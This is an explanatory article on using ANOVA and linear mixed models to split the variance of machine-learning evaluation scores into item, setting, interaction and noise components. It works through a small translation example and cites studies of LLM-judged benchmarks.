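# Variance component analysis of machine-learning evaluation scores with ANOVA and linear mixed models

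## Why evaluation scores vary, and what the analysis asks

Variance component analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in a set of measurements comes from each source. An examination board, for instance, might use it to find out how much essay marks vary because the candidates differ and how much because some examiners mark harshly. In machine learning, the measurements are evaluation scores. A system such as a translation program or a chatbot works through test cases, each output gets a score, and the developers usually publish the average. That average changes if they repeat the evaluation under slightly different conditions.

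Some of the variation comes from hardware. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and because they round at every step, the sums change slightly too. Other variation comes from choices people make. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) point to the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are values developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (which controls how far each training step adjusts the model). They also point to how developers prepare the data and split it into training and test sets. In evaluations of language models, scores can also depend on the wording of the prompt and, where a second model grades the answers, on which model is used as the judge.

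Variation of this kind can reverse a result. Hagmann and colleagues retrained BART+R3F, a method for fine-tuning text-summarization models that at the time led a public leaderboard for a collection of news articles. Its best configuration scored 44.72 on Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, while the best version of the older baseline scored 44.15. Across all 30 combinations of the published hyperparameter choices and five random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random choices), the method averaged 41.06, against 44.15 for the baseline. Both differences were statistically significant, but the first applies to a single well-tuned model and the second to the method as somebody else might run it.

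Given such findings, Hagmann and colleagues prefer to keep the variation and measure where it comes from. Another response is to insist on exact reproducibility, so that anyone with the published code, data and seed gets the published number, but they object that this limits the conclusions to one training configuration on one test set.

### Four items under three settings

Suppose a developer trains a translation model three times, with a different learning rate each time, and scores each version from 0 to 100 on the same four sentences.

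| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 80 |
| Item 2 | 69 | 69 | 57 | 65 |
| Item 3 | 62 | 53 | 50 | 55 |
| Item 4 | 45 | 39 | 36 | 40 |
| Setting mean | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |

An *item* is one test case with its own score. Here it is a sentence, but elsewhere it may be a question or a patient record. A *setting* is one configuration under which the developer scores the items, here a learning rate. Sentence and learning rate are the table's two *factors*, or known sources of variation. The values a factor takes are its *levels*, so sentence has four levels and learning rate has three. The grand mean of all twelve scores is 60, shown in the bottom right corner.

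A developer who publishes the average for the best setting reports 66, though the scores range from 45 to 88. The average would have been 7 points higher, at 73, if the test set had happened not to include item 4, and 6 points lower, at 60, if the developer had settled on learning rate B. A reader who sees only the 66 can't infer either difference.

Scores fall by an average of 6 points from setting A to setting B, but items 1 and 3 lose 9 points each, item 4 loses 6 and item 2 loses nothing. Item 2 then loses 12 points from B to C, where the others lose 6 or 3. This is an *interaction*, a part of the score that depends on the particular combination of item and setting, beyond the general effect of a hard sentence or a bad learning rate. Without interaction or noise, every item's score would fall by exactly 6 points at each step.

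Item 2 may really do well under setting B, or it may have been lucky. To find out, the developer would need *replicates*, which are further scores for the same item under the same setting, for example from repeated runs of a program with some randomness. The table has none, so interaction and noise stay mixed together in the *residual*, the part of the scores that the item and setting effects leave unexplained. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models grade, uses three runs for each combination because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

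Variance component analysis uses such a table to estimate how much the score would vary if the developer drew new sentences from the same source, or new learning rates from the range under consideration. It gives one number for each source of variation. The *variance component* for items is the variance of the item effects in the whole population of sentences from which these four came. The settings, the interaction and the noise also have components where the data can separate them.

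Most textbooks first teach analysis of variance (ANOVA) as a test of whether group means differ at all. With enough data, such a test will detect a difference between learning rates that is too small to matter. A variance component measures the size of the variation from a given source, which can help show how to reduce it. For example, adding test sentences makes the average score depend less on which sentences were chosen, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen learning rate.

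### Crossed and nested designs, fixed and random effects

In the table, every item is paired with every setting, so the two factors are *crossed*. A factor is *nested* when each of its levels occurs within only one level of another factor. Studies often include both arrangements. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately second-language learners express themselves, describes a design in which each model rates every response several times with each prompt. Responses, prompts and models are crossed. Runs are nested within the combinations of these three factors, since the first run for one combination shares only its number with the first run for another.

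*Validity, Reliability, and Significance* (Riezler and Hagmann, 2021) defines a design as *balanced* when every combination of levels that occurs in the experiment has the same number of observations. The example has one score in each of its twelve cells, so it is both crossed and balanced, which makes the arithmetic easiest. Real evaluations often don't meet both conditions, because a training run crashes or there are too many combinations to try them all.

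The distinction between fixed and random effects is harder, because it depends on what the analyst wants to claim, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the developer's company will choose among only these three learning rates. Then each rate has a *fixed effect*, a quantity of interest in itself. Setting A adds 6 points to the grand mean, B adds nothing and C subtracts 6. The four sentences, however, stand in for the ones users will bring, so the analyst gives them *random effects*, treating them as draws from a population and estimating how widely that population varies. A model with both kinds of effect is a *mixed model*.

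The same factor can be treated as fixed or random. For benchmark questions, *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two measures that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions, so the choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the tutorial on learners' responses, prompts and runs may likewise be random, while models may be random or fixed.

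Random effects are harder to justify for hyperparameters than for sentences. A random seed is close to an arbitrary draw, and no particular seed is of interest. But developers choose learning rates from experience and habit. An analyst who gives learning rates random effects assumes a population that nobody has sampled from, and the resulting variance component reflects the range of values the developers tried as much as the model itself.

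### Why averages are not enough

The discussion so far has used all twelve scores. If the developer had kept only the bottom row (66, 60 and 54), the effect of the learning rate on the average would still be visible, but no analysis could recover the item component or the interaction, because very different tables can produce the same three averages. All four items might have scored exactly 66, 60 and 54, in which case the choice of sentences would make no difference. Or two items might have scored 86, 60 and 34 and the other two 46, 60 and 74, in which case setting C would be the best choice for half of the sentences and the worst for the other half.

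Riezler and Hagmann needed both average scores and individual predictions in their work on a neural network that predicts the liver part of the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure in intensive care. To see which hyperparameters affected performance most, they trained 12,150 versions of the network and recorded only each version's mean accuracy on the test set. These averages were enough to compare the hyperparameters with one another. To compare the hyperparameters' effects with the variation among test cases, they then had to record a separate prediction for each of 80,671 clinical measurement points, using a smaller grid of 27 versions.

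Language models can also behave differently on tasks where their average scores are equal. NIST reports that the models in one evaluation averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent than on the logic problems when they faced the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question.

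The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard item-level scores after using them to compute an aggregate. It presents a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that keeping item-level data is feasible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single statistical model to results from many benchmarks, but uses average scores because item-level data were unavailable for many of them. As a result, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the analysis, even though the answers would be the same.

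### Where the method comes from

Nerlove (2002), in *Essays in Panel Data Econometrics*, begins the history of variance components with the astronomer George Biddell Airy, who published a monograph on errors of observation in 1861. The British statistician Ronald Fisher used components of variance in a 1918 study of Mendelian heredity, which also introduced the term "variance", according to Solomon's *Components of variance*. In the 1920s Fisher developed the analysis of variance on data from crop trials, and his 1925 textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* made it widely known.

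Educational testing researchers adopted the analysis of variance because examiners and exam questions vary, much as fields and fertilizers do in agricultural experiments. Classical test theory had given each measurement a single error term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues used the analysis of variance to divide that error into components, and called the result generalizability theory. The theory estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions holds for other conditions that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date the theory to the 1972 monograph by Cronbach's group, though the research behind it was done mainly in the 1960s and its beginnings could be traced to the 1920s. The machine-learning literature draws mostly on Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

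Riezler and Hagmann made the transfer in stages. They first applied the theory to people, in an experiment where ten raters each marked or corrected the same five machine-translated sentences three times. Then they replaced the raters with hyperparameter settings and kept the sentences. The 2023 paper with Meier turned this into a general procedure for comparing trained models. For estimation, they replaced Fisher's and Brennan's equations with a linear mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects. Statisticians were already moving that way in 1995, when *An overview of variance component estimation* described likelihood methods as taking over from the older ones, which have few good properties when the data are unbalanced.

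Other researchers had applied these tools to machine learning before Hagmann and colleagues. Frank Hutter and colleagues used ANOVA-like techniques in 2014 to rank hyperparameters by importance, and Nicola Ferro and Gianmaria Silvello applied mixed models to the components of search engines in 2016. In *DECoVaC* (2019), Boquet, Delisle and colleagues took an approach closer to Hagmann's. They planned 9,000 training runs of three image classifiers that learn from a handful of examples, and fitted a linear mixed model with random effects for seeds and hyperparameter configurations. But each run supplied only one test accuracy, so their model has no term for items. Hagmann and colleagues similarly criticize the earlier ANOVA studies for leaving out how hyperparameters interact with the properties of the data.

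More recent studies of language models have added new factors to the same framework. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), for example, the items are responses to safety-benchmark prompts, and the models that judge those responses take the place of the learning rates.

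## Splitting the variance with classical ANOVA

Classical analysis of variance begins by taking each score apart. In the example table, item 1 scored 88 under setting A. Of those 88 points, 60 are the grand mean. Another 20 come from item 1, an easy sentence that averages 80, and 6 come from setting A, a good learning rate that averages 66. The remaining 2 points belong to neither. Every score in the table splits in the same way:

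Y = μ + (μ_s − μ) + (μ_r − μ) + (Y − μ_s − μ_r + μ)

Y is the score, μ the grand mean, μ_s the mean for the item (s for sentence) and μ_r the mean for the setting. The equation splits each score into the grand mean, the item effect, the setting effect and the residual. Hagmann and colleagues, who use it for sentences and regularization settings, call it tautological because everything on the right-hand side except Y cancels out. It therefore holds for any set of numbers.

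These are the twelve residuals:

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Item 2 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Item 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The largest belongs to item 2 under setting B. Item 2 is the sentence whose score did not drop when the learning rate changed from A to B.

The equation becomes useful once the analyst treats the table as a sample. μ is then the mean over all the sentences and learning rates that the developer might have drawn. μ_s is the average that one sentence would get across all those learning rates, and μ_r the average that one learning rate would get across all those sentences. The means in the margins of the table only estimate these quantities. If the item effects, setting effects and residuals are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

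σ²_total = σ²_s + σ²_r + σ²_res

Whether the terms are uncorrelated depends on the sampling. If the developer draws the sentences and the learning rates independently and scores every sentence under every rate, easy sentences are no more likely than hard ones to be scored under a good rate. This is no longer true if, for example, the developer tries the hardest sentences only with the most promising rate. The equation also has a single residual variance for the whole table. If scores for hard sentences fluctuate more than scores for easy ones, σ²_res is an average that may describe neither group well. The estimates below don't require normal distributions, but the usual confidence intervals and significance tests do.

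### From sums of squares to components

We first square the effects and add them up over all twelve cells. The item effects are 20, 5, −5 and −20, and their squares add up to 850. Each item has three scores, so the *sum of squares* for items is 3 × 850 = 2550. The setting effects are 6, 0 and −6, and each setting has four scores, so the sum of squares for settings is 4 × 72 = 288. The squared residuals add up to 42. Because the table is balanced, these three sums add up to exactly 2880, the sum of the squared distances of the twelve scores from 60.

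A factor with more levels has more effects to square, so we divide each sum of squares by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of effects that can vary freely. The four item effects must add up to zero, so only three are free. Likewise, two of the three setting effects are free. The residuals must add up to zero in every row and column, so (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 are free. Dividing gives *mean squares* of 850 for items, 144 for settings and 7 for the residual.

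A mean square includes residual variance as well as the variance component we want to estimate. Even if all sentences were equally hard, the item means would differ somewhat, because each averages only three scores and the residuals in those scores don't cancel perfectly. The expected variance among the item means is σ²_s + σ²_res/3. The setting effects don't contribute, since every item has scores at the same three learning rates, which shift all the item means equally. The item mean square is three times the variance of the item means, so its expected value, called the *expected mean square*, is 3σ²_s + σ²_res. For settings, where each mean averages four scores, the expected mean square is 4σ²_r + σ²_res.

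The last step is to set each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solve for the variance components. In a balanced design, this only requires working up from the bottom row of the table, as *Analysis of Variance* (Gelman, 2005) explains. The residual component is 7, the setting component is (144 − 7)/4 = 34.25, and the item component is (850 − 7)/3 = 281.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component | Share |
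|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2550 | 3 | 850 | σ²_res + 3σ²_s | 281 | 87.2% |
| Settings | 288 | 2 | 144 | σ²_res + 4σ²_r | 34.25 | 10.6% |
| Residual | 42 | 6 | 7 | σ²_res | 7 | 2.2% |

These solutions are the *ANOVA estimators*. Gelman also gives an easier way to picture the subtraction. The three setting means (66, 60 and 54) have a variance of 36. The average of four residuals has a variance of 7/4 = 1.75. Subtracting this from 36 leaves 34.25 for the learning rates.

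The usual significance test divides the same mean squares. The ratio is 144/7, or about 20.6, far more than we would expect if the learning rate had no effect. Taking square roots returns the variance components to the scale of the scores. A newly drawn sentence would typically lie about 17 points from the population mean, and a new learning rate would typically shift the average by about 6 points. Both figures are rough because they come from only four sentences and three learning rates.

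### Shares of variance and shares of the sum of squares

A shortcut is to divide each sum of squares by the total instead of using the expected mean squares. In the example, this gives 88.5% for items, 10.0% for settings and 1.5% for the residual, which are close but not equal to the shares in the table above.

The total sum of squares, 2880, contains all three components in unequal amounts. Substituting the expected mean squares shows that it equals 9σ²_s + 8σ²_r + 11σ²_res, where the weights depend only on the number of rows and columns in the table. The sums of squares for items and settings also include some of the residual variation. Of its 77 points (11 × 7), 21 are in the sum for items, 14 are in the sum for settings, and only 42 are in the residual sum of squares.

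This matters little in the example because the residual is so small, but a great deal in a noisy table. If a developer filled a table of four rows and three columns with random numbers, the rows would on average account for 27% of the sum of squares and the columns for 18%, although neither has any effect. The ANOVA variance estimates for rows and columns would average zero.

The number of levels can distort the comparison even without noise. With 1,000 items, two learning rates and equal variance components, the sum of squares for items will be about twice the sum for learning rates. Items would still have the larger sum if the learning-rate component were one and a half times as large as the item component. Gelman makes the same complaint about the standard ANOVA table, which people read to see which source matters most, although the rows with the largest sums of squares needn't have the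 largest components. Shares of the sum of squares from two machine-learning studies therefore aren't comparable if one tried three learning rates and the other thirty.

### Separating interaction from noise

With one score per cell, the residual mean square of 7 estimates only the sum of the interaction variance σ²_sr and the noise variance σ²_e. An interaction variance of 7 with no noise fits the table exactly as well as a noise variance of 7 with no interaction. Iowa State University's lecture notes *Key points and formulae Week 4* give a greenhouse example of the same problem. If the experimenter measures each plant only once, every measurement combines differences between plants with measurement error, so the experimenter can estimate only the sum of the two variances.

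This problem doesn't affect the components for items and settings. Interaction and noise inflate the variance of the item means in the same proportion, so subtracting the residual mean square removes both, regardless of how much each contributes.

Replicates make the separation possible. Suppose the developer scores each of the twelve combinations twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two scores in every cell differ by 2 points and average to the value in the original table. Each score then lies 1 point from its cell mean. The 24 squared distances add up to 24, and with one degree of freedom per cell the mean square for noise is 24/12 = 2. The other mean squares double, because every effect now counts for twice as many scores. The expected values follow the formulas in Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects*, another set of lecture notes:

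| Source | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1700 | σ²_e + 2σ²_sr + 6σ²_s | 281 |
| Settings | 288 | σ²_e + 2σ²_sr + 8σ²_r | 34.25 |
| Interaction | 14 | σ²_e + 2σ²_sr | 6 |
| Noise | 2 | σ²_e | 2 |

In this case most of the old residual was interaction, and the effect of the learning rate probably does differ for item 2. If the pairs had differed by 4 points, the noise component would have been 8 and the interaction only 3. The developer can shrink the noise by averaging over more runs, but this won't remove a real interaction.

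The meaning of the noise component depends on which step the developer repeats. Querying the same trained model again captures the randomness in how it generates output, and retraining it with a new seed adds the randomness of training. A deterministic system produces the same score when the run is repeated.

Researchers who evaluate search engines met this last difficulty early. In their experiments the items are search topics and the settings are competing systems, usually with one score for each pair. *System Effect Estimation by Sharding* (2021) reports that Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein could not model the interaction between topic and system because they had no replicates, although later work suggested that it should be large. The paper also describes two ways to obtain replicates. Bodoff and Li used multiple judgments of which documents were relevant. Ferro, Sanderson, Voorhees and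 others divided the document collection into parts, called shards, and scored each system on each shard. However, a shard may contain no relevant document for some topic, and then there is nothing to score.

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question again, so replicates require only computing time. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. For each model, they split the variance of the pass-or-fail results into differences between problems and differences between runs on the same problem. They conclude that, on their benchmark, repeating runs matters mainly for making it possible to estimate these components, and less for making the average score precise. Two or three runs worked nearly as well as five. When they used two or three runs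 on half of the problems to predict, for the other half, the share of variance due to differences between problems, the average error was between 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.08 for five runs.

Other studies had no replicates. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven language models from different companies to score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers of large US firms answer analysts' questions. Each model scored each call once on each of thirteen measures, such as sentiment and integrity. The design is the same as in the example table but much larger, and they computed the components from mean squares in the same way. Averaged over the thirteen measures, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring higher than others overall, and 32.2% from the residual.

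Boustanifar and Mansouri acknowledge that this residual includes both random noise and systematic differences in how particular models read particular calls. Later they attribute much of the disagreement to the systematic differences. They may well be right, since they set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero, which should keep the noise small. But the variance components can't confirm this. A second round of scores for even a fraction of the calls would have shown how much of the 32.2% was noise.

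### Two facets and their interactions

Evaluations of language models often vary more than one condition at a time. Generalizability theory calls each such condition a *facet*, as distinct from the items whose differences the scores should capture. Suppose several language models act as judges of the same responses, each using several wordings of the instructions. The facets are then the prompt q and the judging model m, and the score of item s is

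Y_sqm = μ + ν_s + ν_q + ν_m + ν_sq + ν_sm + ν_qm + ε_sqm

Here ν_s is short for μ_s − μ, and likewise for ν_q and ν_m. Each term with two subscripts is an interaction. For items and prompts it is ν_sq = μ_sq − μ_s − μ_q + μ. The last term, ε_sqm, is the residual. Riezler and Hagmann write out the same model for sentences, human raters and repeated ratings. Under the same assumptions as before, the variances again add up:

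σ²_total = σ²_s + σ²_q + σ²_m + σ²_sq + σ²_sm + σ²_qm + σ²_res

When each combination has only one score, the residual contains both the three-way interaction and the noise. Repeated runs within each combination separate the two, giving eight components in total.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through such a design with artificial data. It has 120 responses by language learners, four prompts, three judging models and five runs per combination, 7,200 ratings in all on a scale from 0 to 5. The simulated components are as follows:

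| Source | What a large value would mean | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Responses differ in quality | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | Some prompts give higher ratings overall | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | Some models give higher ratings overall | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Responses × prompts | Prompts rank the responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Responses × models | Models rank the responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
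| Prompts × models | A prompt's severity depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Three-way interaction | The ranking depends on the pairing of prompt and model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs and other noise | Ratings change from run to run | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The tutorial obtained these figures from a linear mixed model, but the ANOVA equations gave the same values to three decimals. The equations get longer as facets are added, because the mean square for responses then contains the noise and every interaction that involves responses, and subtracting one other mean square can't remove them all. Estimating the response variance means taking the response mean square, subtracting those for responses × prompts and responses × models, adding back the one for the three-way interaction (which would otherwise be subtracted twice), and dividing the result by 60, the number of ratings per response.

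An ANOVA without interactions has only *main effects*, the general effects of responses, prompts and models, and all other variation goes into the residual. For the tutorial's data, the components in the table imply a residual of about 0.32, a fifth of the total variance. Only a third of that residual would be variation between runs, so someone who took all of it for run-to-run noise would spend money on repeated runs that could reduce only that third. The response component would also rise, from 1.09 to about 1.16, because the average of a response over just three models and four prompts retains some of the interaction.

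Such a residual can be large in real data. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, asked three commercial language-model services about 20 brands in eight languages, using 15 prompts. An automatic classifier scored how positive or negative each of the 12,933 answers was. In a model with main effects for brand, language, service and prompt, the residual accounted for 69.3% of the variance. Żatuchin warns against concluding that the answers are mostly random, because the residual includes interactions and other structure that the model leaves out, as well as differences between repeated answers. Only three of the prompts had repeated answers, and the other twelve had one answer for each combination of brand, language and service.

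The same study shows how the assumption of a constant residual variance can fail. The classifier gave exactly zero to almost 92% of the answers, and 591 of the 668 negative scores were for answers in English. When Żatuchin left English out, the residual variance fell by more than half, from 0.029 to 0.013, but its share of the total rose to 91.3% because the total fell by a larger proportion. A single residual variance therefore described the eight languages poorly, and the percentages alone would not have shown the drop.

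### Negative estimates

The ANOVA method can produce a negative variance estimate because it subtracts one mean square from another. Suppose the learning rate had made little difference in the example, with setting means of about 61.1, 60 and 58.9 and the same residuals. The mean square for settings would be about 5 and the residual mean square would still be 7, so the estimated setting component would be (5 − 7)/4 = −0.5. The three means would be closer together than one would expect from the residuals alone.

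Chance often produces a negative estimate, even though no population has a negative variance. If the effects and the noise follow normal distributions and the learning rate has no effect, a table with four items and three settings will give a negative setting component 58% of the time. Even if the true component is as large as the residual, the estimate will still be negative 18% of the time. A negative estimate from a small table is therefore weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter. The documentation of SAS, a statistics package, also lists ordinary variability in the data as a possible cause when the true component is positive.

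Outliers are another common cause of negative estimates, and they occur easily in machine learning. Suppose the evaluation script fails to read the translation of item 1 under setting A and records a 0 instead of 88. The residual mean square jumps from 7 to 594, while the mean square for items drops to 322 and the one for settings rises to 261. The item component is now about −91 and the setting component about −83, although only one of the twelve scores has changed. Anyone who replaced both estimates with zero would conclude that neither sentences nor learning rates matter.

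The model may also be wrong for the data. The notes from Iowa State University mention unequal residual variances as a frequent cause of negative estimates, and recommend checking for them by plotting the residuals against the predicted values. They also mention negative correlation, which arises when plants in the same container compete with each other. Rankings are negatively correlated too. If a judge ranks the three translations of each sentence from 1 to 3, every sentence has an average rank of 2, so the mean square for items is zero. The item component is then minus one third of the residual mean square, however many sentences the developer adds. A better rank for one setting forces a worse rank on another, which a negative correlation can represent but independent random effects can't. In Iowa State University's example, a component of −0.27 for containers and one of 2.00 for plants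 within containers correspond to a correlation of −0.16 between plants in the same container.

Once analysts have ruled out bad data and a bad model, they usually set a negative estimate to zero. SAS calls this common practice, and Gelman builds it into the formula for the estimator. The ANOVA estimator is right on average because its overestimates and underestimates balance, so replacing negative values with zero makes it too high on average.

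Setting a component to zero may also mean re-estimating the others. In a factory experiment from the Purdue University notes, three operators measured 20 parts twice each. The interaction between operator and part had a mean square of 0.71, smaller than the 0.99 for measurement error, so its component was (0.71 − 0.99)/2 = −0.14. If the interaction really is zero, its mean square is a second estimate of the measurement error, and ignoring it would discard information. Thompson (1962), in *The Problem of Negative Estimates of Variance Components*, proposed pooling the smallest mean square in the table, unless it is the one for error, with the mean square below it in the hierarchy. For the factory data, adding the two sums of squares and dividing by their combined degrees of freedom gives a measurement error of (27.05 + 59.50)/(38 + 60) = 0.88. Restricted maximum likelihood, the likelihood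 method that most software now uses, gives the same 0.88 and an interaction of zero.

Setting a negative variance estimate to zero can cause problems if the software then drops the term without comment. Iowa State University's notes warn that an analysis without the container effect treats plants from the same container as independent, so the standard errors for comparing treatments are wrong. The same problem arises in an evaluation if the item component is set to zero and repeated scores of one question then count as separate questions. The notes suggest keeping the negative estimate, which some programs allow, or rewriting the model in terms of correlations.

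Items seldom cause this trouble, because evaluations tend to have many of them and they differ a lot. Zhou and colleagues used an estimator that can go negative, but their component for problems was positive for all 16 models. Higher interactions are more likely to cause it. Gelman expects, and even hopes, to find many of them near zero in a large table, because the analyst can then concentrate on the few sources that matter. But a component estimated at zero may not be zero. In one of Gelman's examples, the best single estimate of a standard deviation is 0, but the data are also compatible with values of 10 or 20. He therefore prefers a Bayesian analysis, which averages over the plausible values instead of treating the effect as known to be absent.

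## Estimating the components with a linear mixed model

The ANOVA method needs a new set of equations for each design. A linear mixed model uses the same equation for all of them. The analyst writes down how items, settings and noise combine to produce a score, and the software looks for the variances under which the observed scores would be most probable. Hagmann and colleagues use this general form:

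Y = Xβ + Zb + ε, with b ~ N(0, ψ) and ε ~ N(0, Λ)

Y is the list of scores, β contains the fixed effects, b the random effects and ε the residuals. N(0, ψ) is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix ψ, which has the variances of the random effects on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. X and Z contain known numbers that link each score to its effects. For the four sentences and three learning rates, they look like this:

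| Score (Y) | X: mean | Z: item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 79 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 73 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 69 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 69 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 62 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 53 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
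| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row means 88 = μ + b₁ + b_A + ε. The only fixed effect is the grand mean μ, so X is a single column of ones. With seven random effects, ψ is a seven-by-seven matrix with σ²_s in the first four diagonal places, σ²_r in the last three, and zeros elsewhere. The zeros express the assumption that the effects are independent. Λ has σ²_res in all twelve diagonal places. The analyst therefore only has to estimate μ and the three variances.

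These assumptions determine how strongly any two scores in the table should resemble each other. The covariance matrix of the scores is V = ZψZᵀ + Λ, where Zᵀ is Z with rows and columns exchanged. Its entries take only four different values, shown here with the estimates from the ANOVA:

| Two scores that share | Covariance | Estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and setting (a score with itself) | σ²_s + σ²_r + σ²_res | 322.25 | 1 |
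| The item only | σ²_s | 281 | 0.87 |
| The setting only | σ²_r | 34.25 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores for each sentence are nearly identical, so the twelve scores provide much less information about the population of sentences than one score from each of twelve different sentences would.

### Maximum likelihood and REML

Suppose the analyst proposes values for μ and the three variances. The normal distribution then gives a probability density for the twelve observed scores. Seen as a function of the proposed values, this density is the *likelihood*. Its logarithm is

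log L = −½ [n log 2π + log|V| + (Y − Xβ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (Y − Xβ)]

where n is the number of scores. The random effects don't appear, because the formula averages over all the values they could have taken. Statisticians therefore call it the *marginal* likelihood. The determinant |V| grows with the variances, so proposing needlessly large ones lowers the likelihood. The last term measures how far the scores lie from their mean relative to the proposed variances, and it becomes large if they are too small. Maximum likelihood (ML) chooses the values that strike the best balance.

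ML estimates of variances tend to be too low. For example, the four item means (80, 65, 55 and 40) average 60, and their squared distances from 60 add up to 850. If we treat the four means as a simple sample, ML divides this sum by 4 and gives a variance of 212.5, whereas the usual sample variance divides by 3 and gives 283.3. The sum of squares is smallest around the sample mean, so it would be larger around the population mean, which is almost certainly a different number. On average, the sum around the sample mean is n − 1 times the population variance, so dividing it by n underestimates the variance on average.

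*Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) solves this problem by using only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the fixed effects. For the four item means, we could take the differences 80 − 65, 65 − 55 and 55 − 40. The population mean cancels, and the variance that makes these differences most probable is 850/3. Averaging the likelihood over all possible values of the mean gives the same result.

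For the full table, ML gives components of about 219 for items, 31.5 for settings and 7.0 for the residual. REML gives 281, 34.25 and 7. With a thousand sentences, the difference in the item component would be negligible. The difference between the methods can still matter when the model has many fixed effects, because ML does not account for the degrees of freedom used to estimate them. If the analyst treats the three learning rates as fixed effects, the ML estimates are 210.75 for items and 5.25 for the residual, exactly three quarters of the REML values.

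REML is therefore the usual choice for variance components. Likelihood-ratio tests between models with different fixed effects still require ML, because REML would use a different part of the data for each model. Hagmann and colleagues use such a test to compare a new system with a baseline, where one model gives both systems the same mean and the other gives them separate means.

### Fitting the model with lme4

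Many analysts fit these models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe its formula notation. For items crossed with settings, the formula is

`score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | setting)`

The 1 outside the brackets is the grand mean, and each bracket adds one random effect per level of the factor after the bar. If the developer has replicates, a further term separates the interaction from the noise:

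`score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | setting) + (1 | item:setting)`

With the replicated scores from the previous section, this model gives 281, 34.25, 6 and 2, the same estimates as the ANOVA. Without replicates, the model would have twelve interaction effects for twelve scores, so lme4 stops with an error. For nested factors, `(1 | model/run)` is shorthand for `(1 | model) + (1 | model:run)`. The formula `score ~ setting + (1 | item)` treats the learning rates as fixed effects.

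The software searches only over the ratio of each random-effect standard deviation to the residual standard deviation. The example has two such ratios, one for items and one for settings. For each trial pair, the software finds the best values of the mean and the seven random effects by *penalized least squares*, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals plus a penalty on the squared random effects. The penalty is heavier when the ratio is small. The residual variance then follows from a simple formula.

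By default, lme4 starts with both relative standard deviations at 1. In the example, these values give a residual variance of 67, which is far too high because the penalty keeps the model from attributing the large differences between sentences to the sentences themselves. The program then tries other pairs of values until the REML criterion (minus twice the restricted log-likelihood) stops falling. It ends at 6.34 for items and 2.21 for settings, where the criterion is 11.8 lower than at the start and the residual variance is 7. Multiplying 7 by the squares of 6.34 and 2.21 gives the variance components, 281 for items and 34.25 for settings.

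Each trial requires solving a system of equations, which would be impractical for large evaluations if the software stored every zero in Z. For the liver predictions that Riezler and Hagmann collected, with 80,671 measurement points and 27 versions of a network, Z would have about 2.2 million rows and 80,698 columns, with only two nonzero entries in each row. The software stores only these entries, using a sparse matrix. It also works out only once where nonzero numbers can appear in the solution, since these positions don't change between trials.

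### Predicted effects and shrinkage

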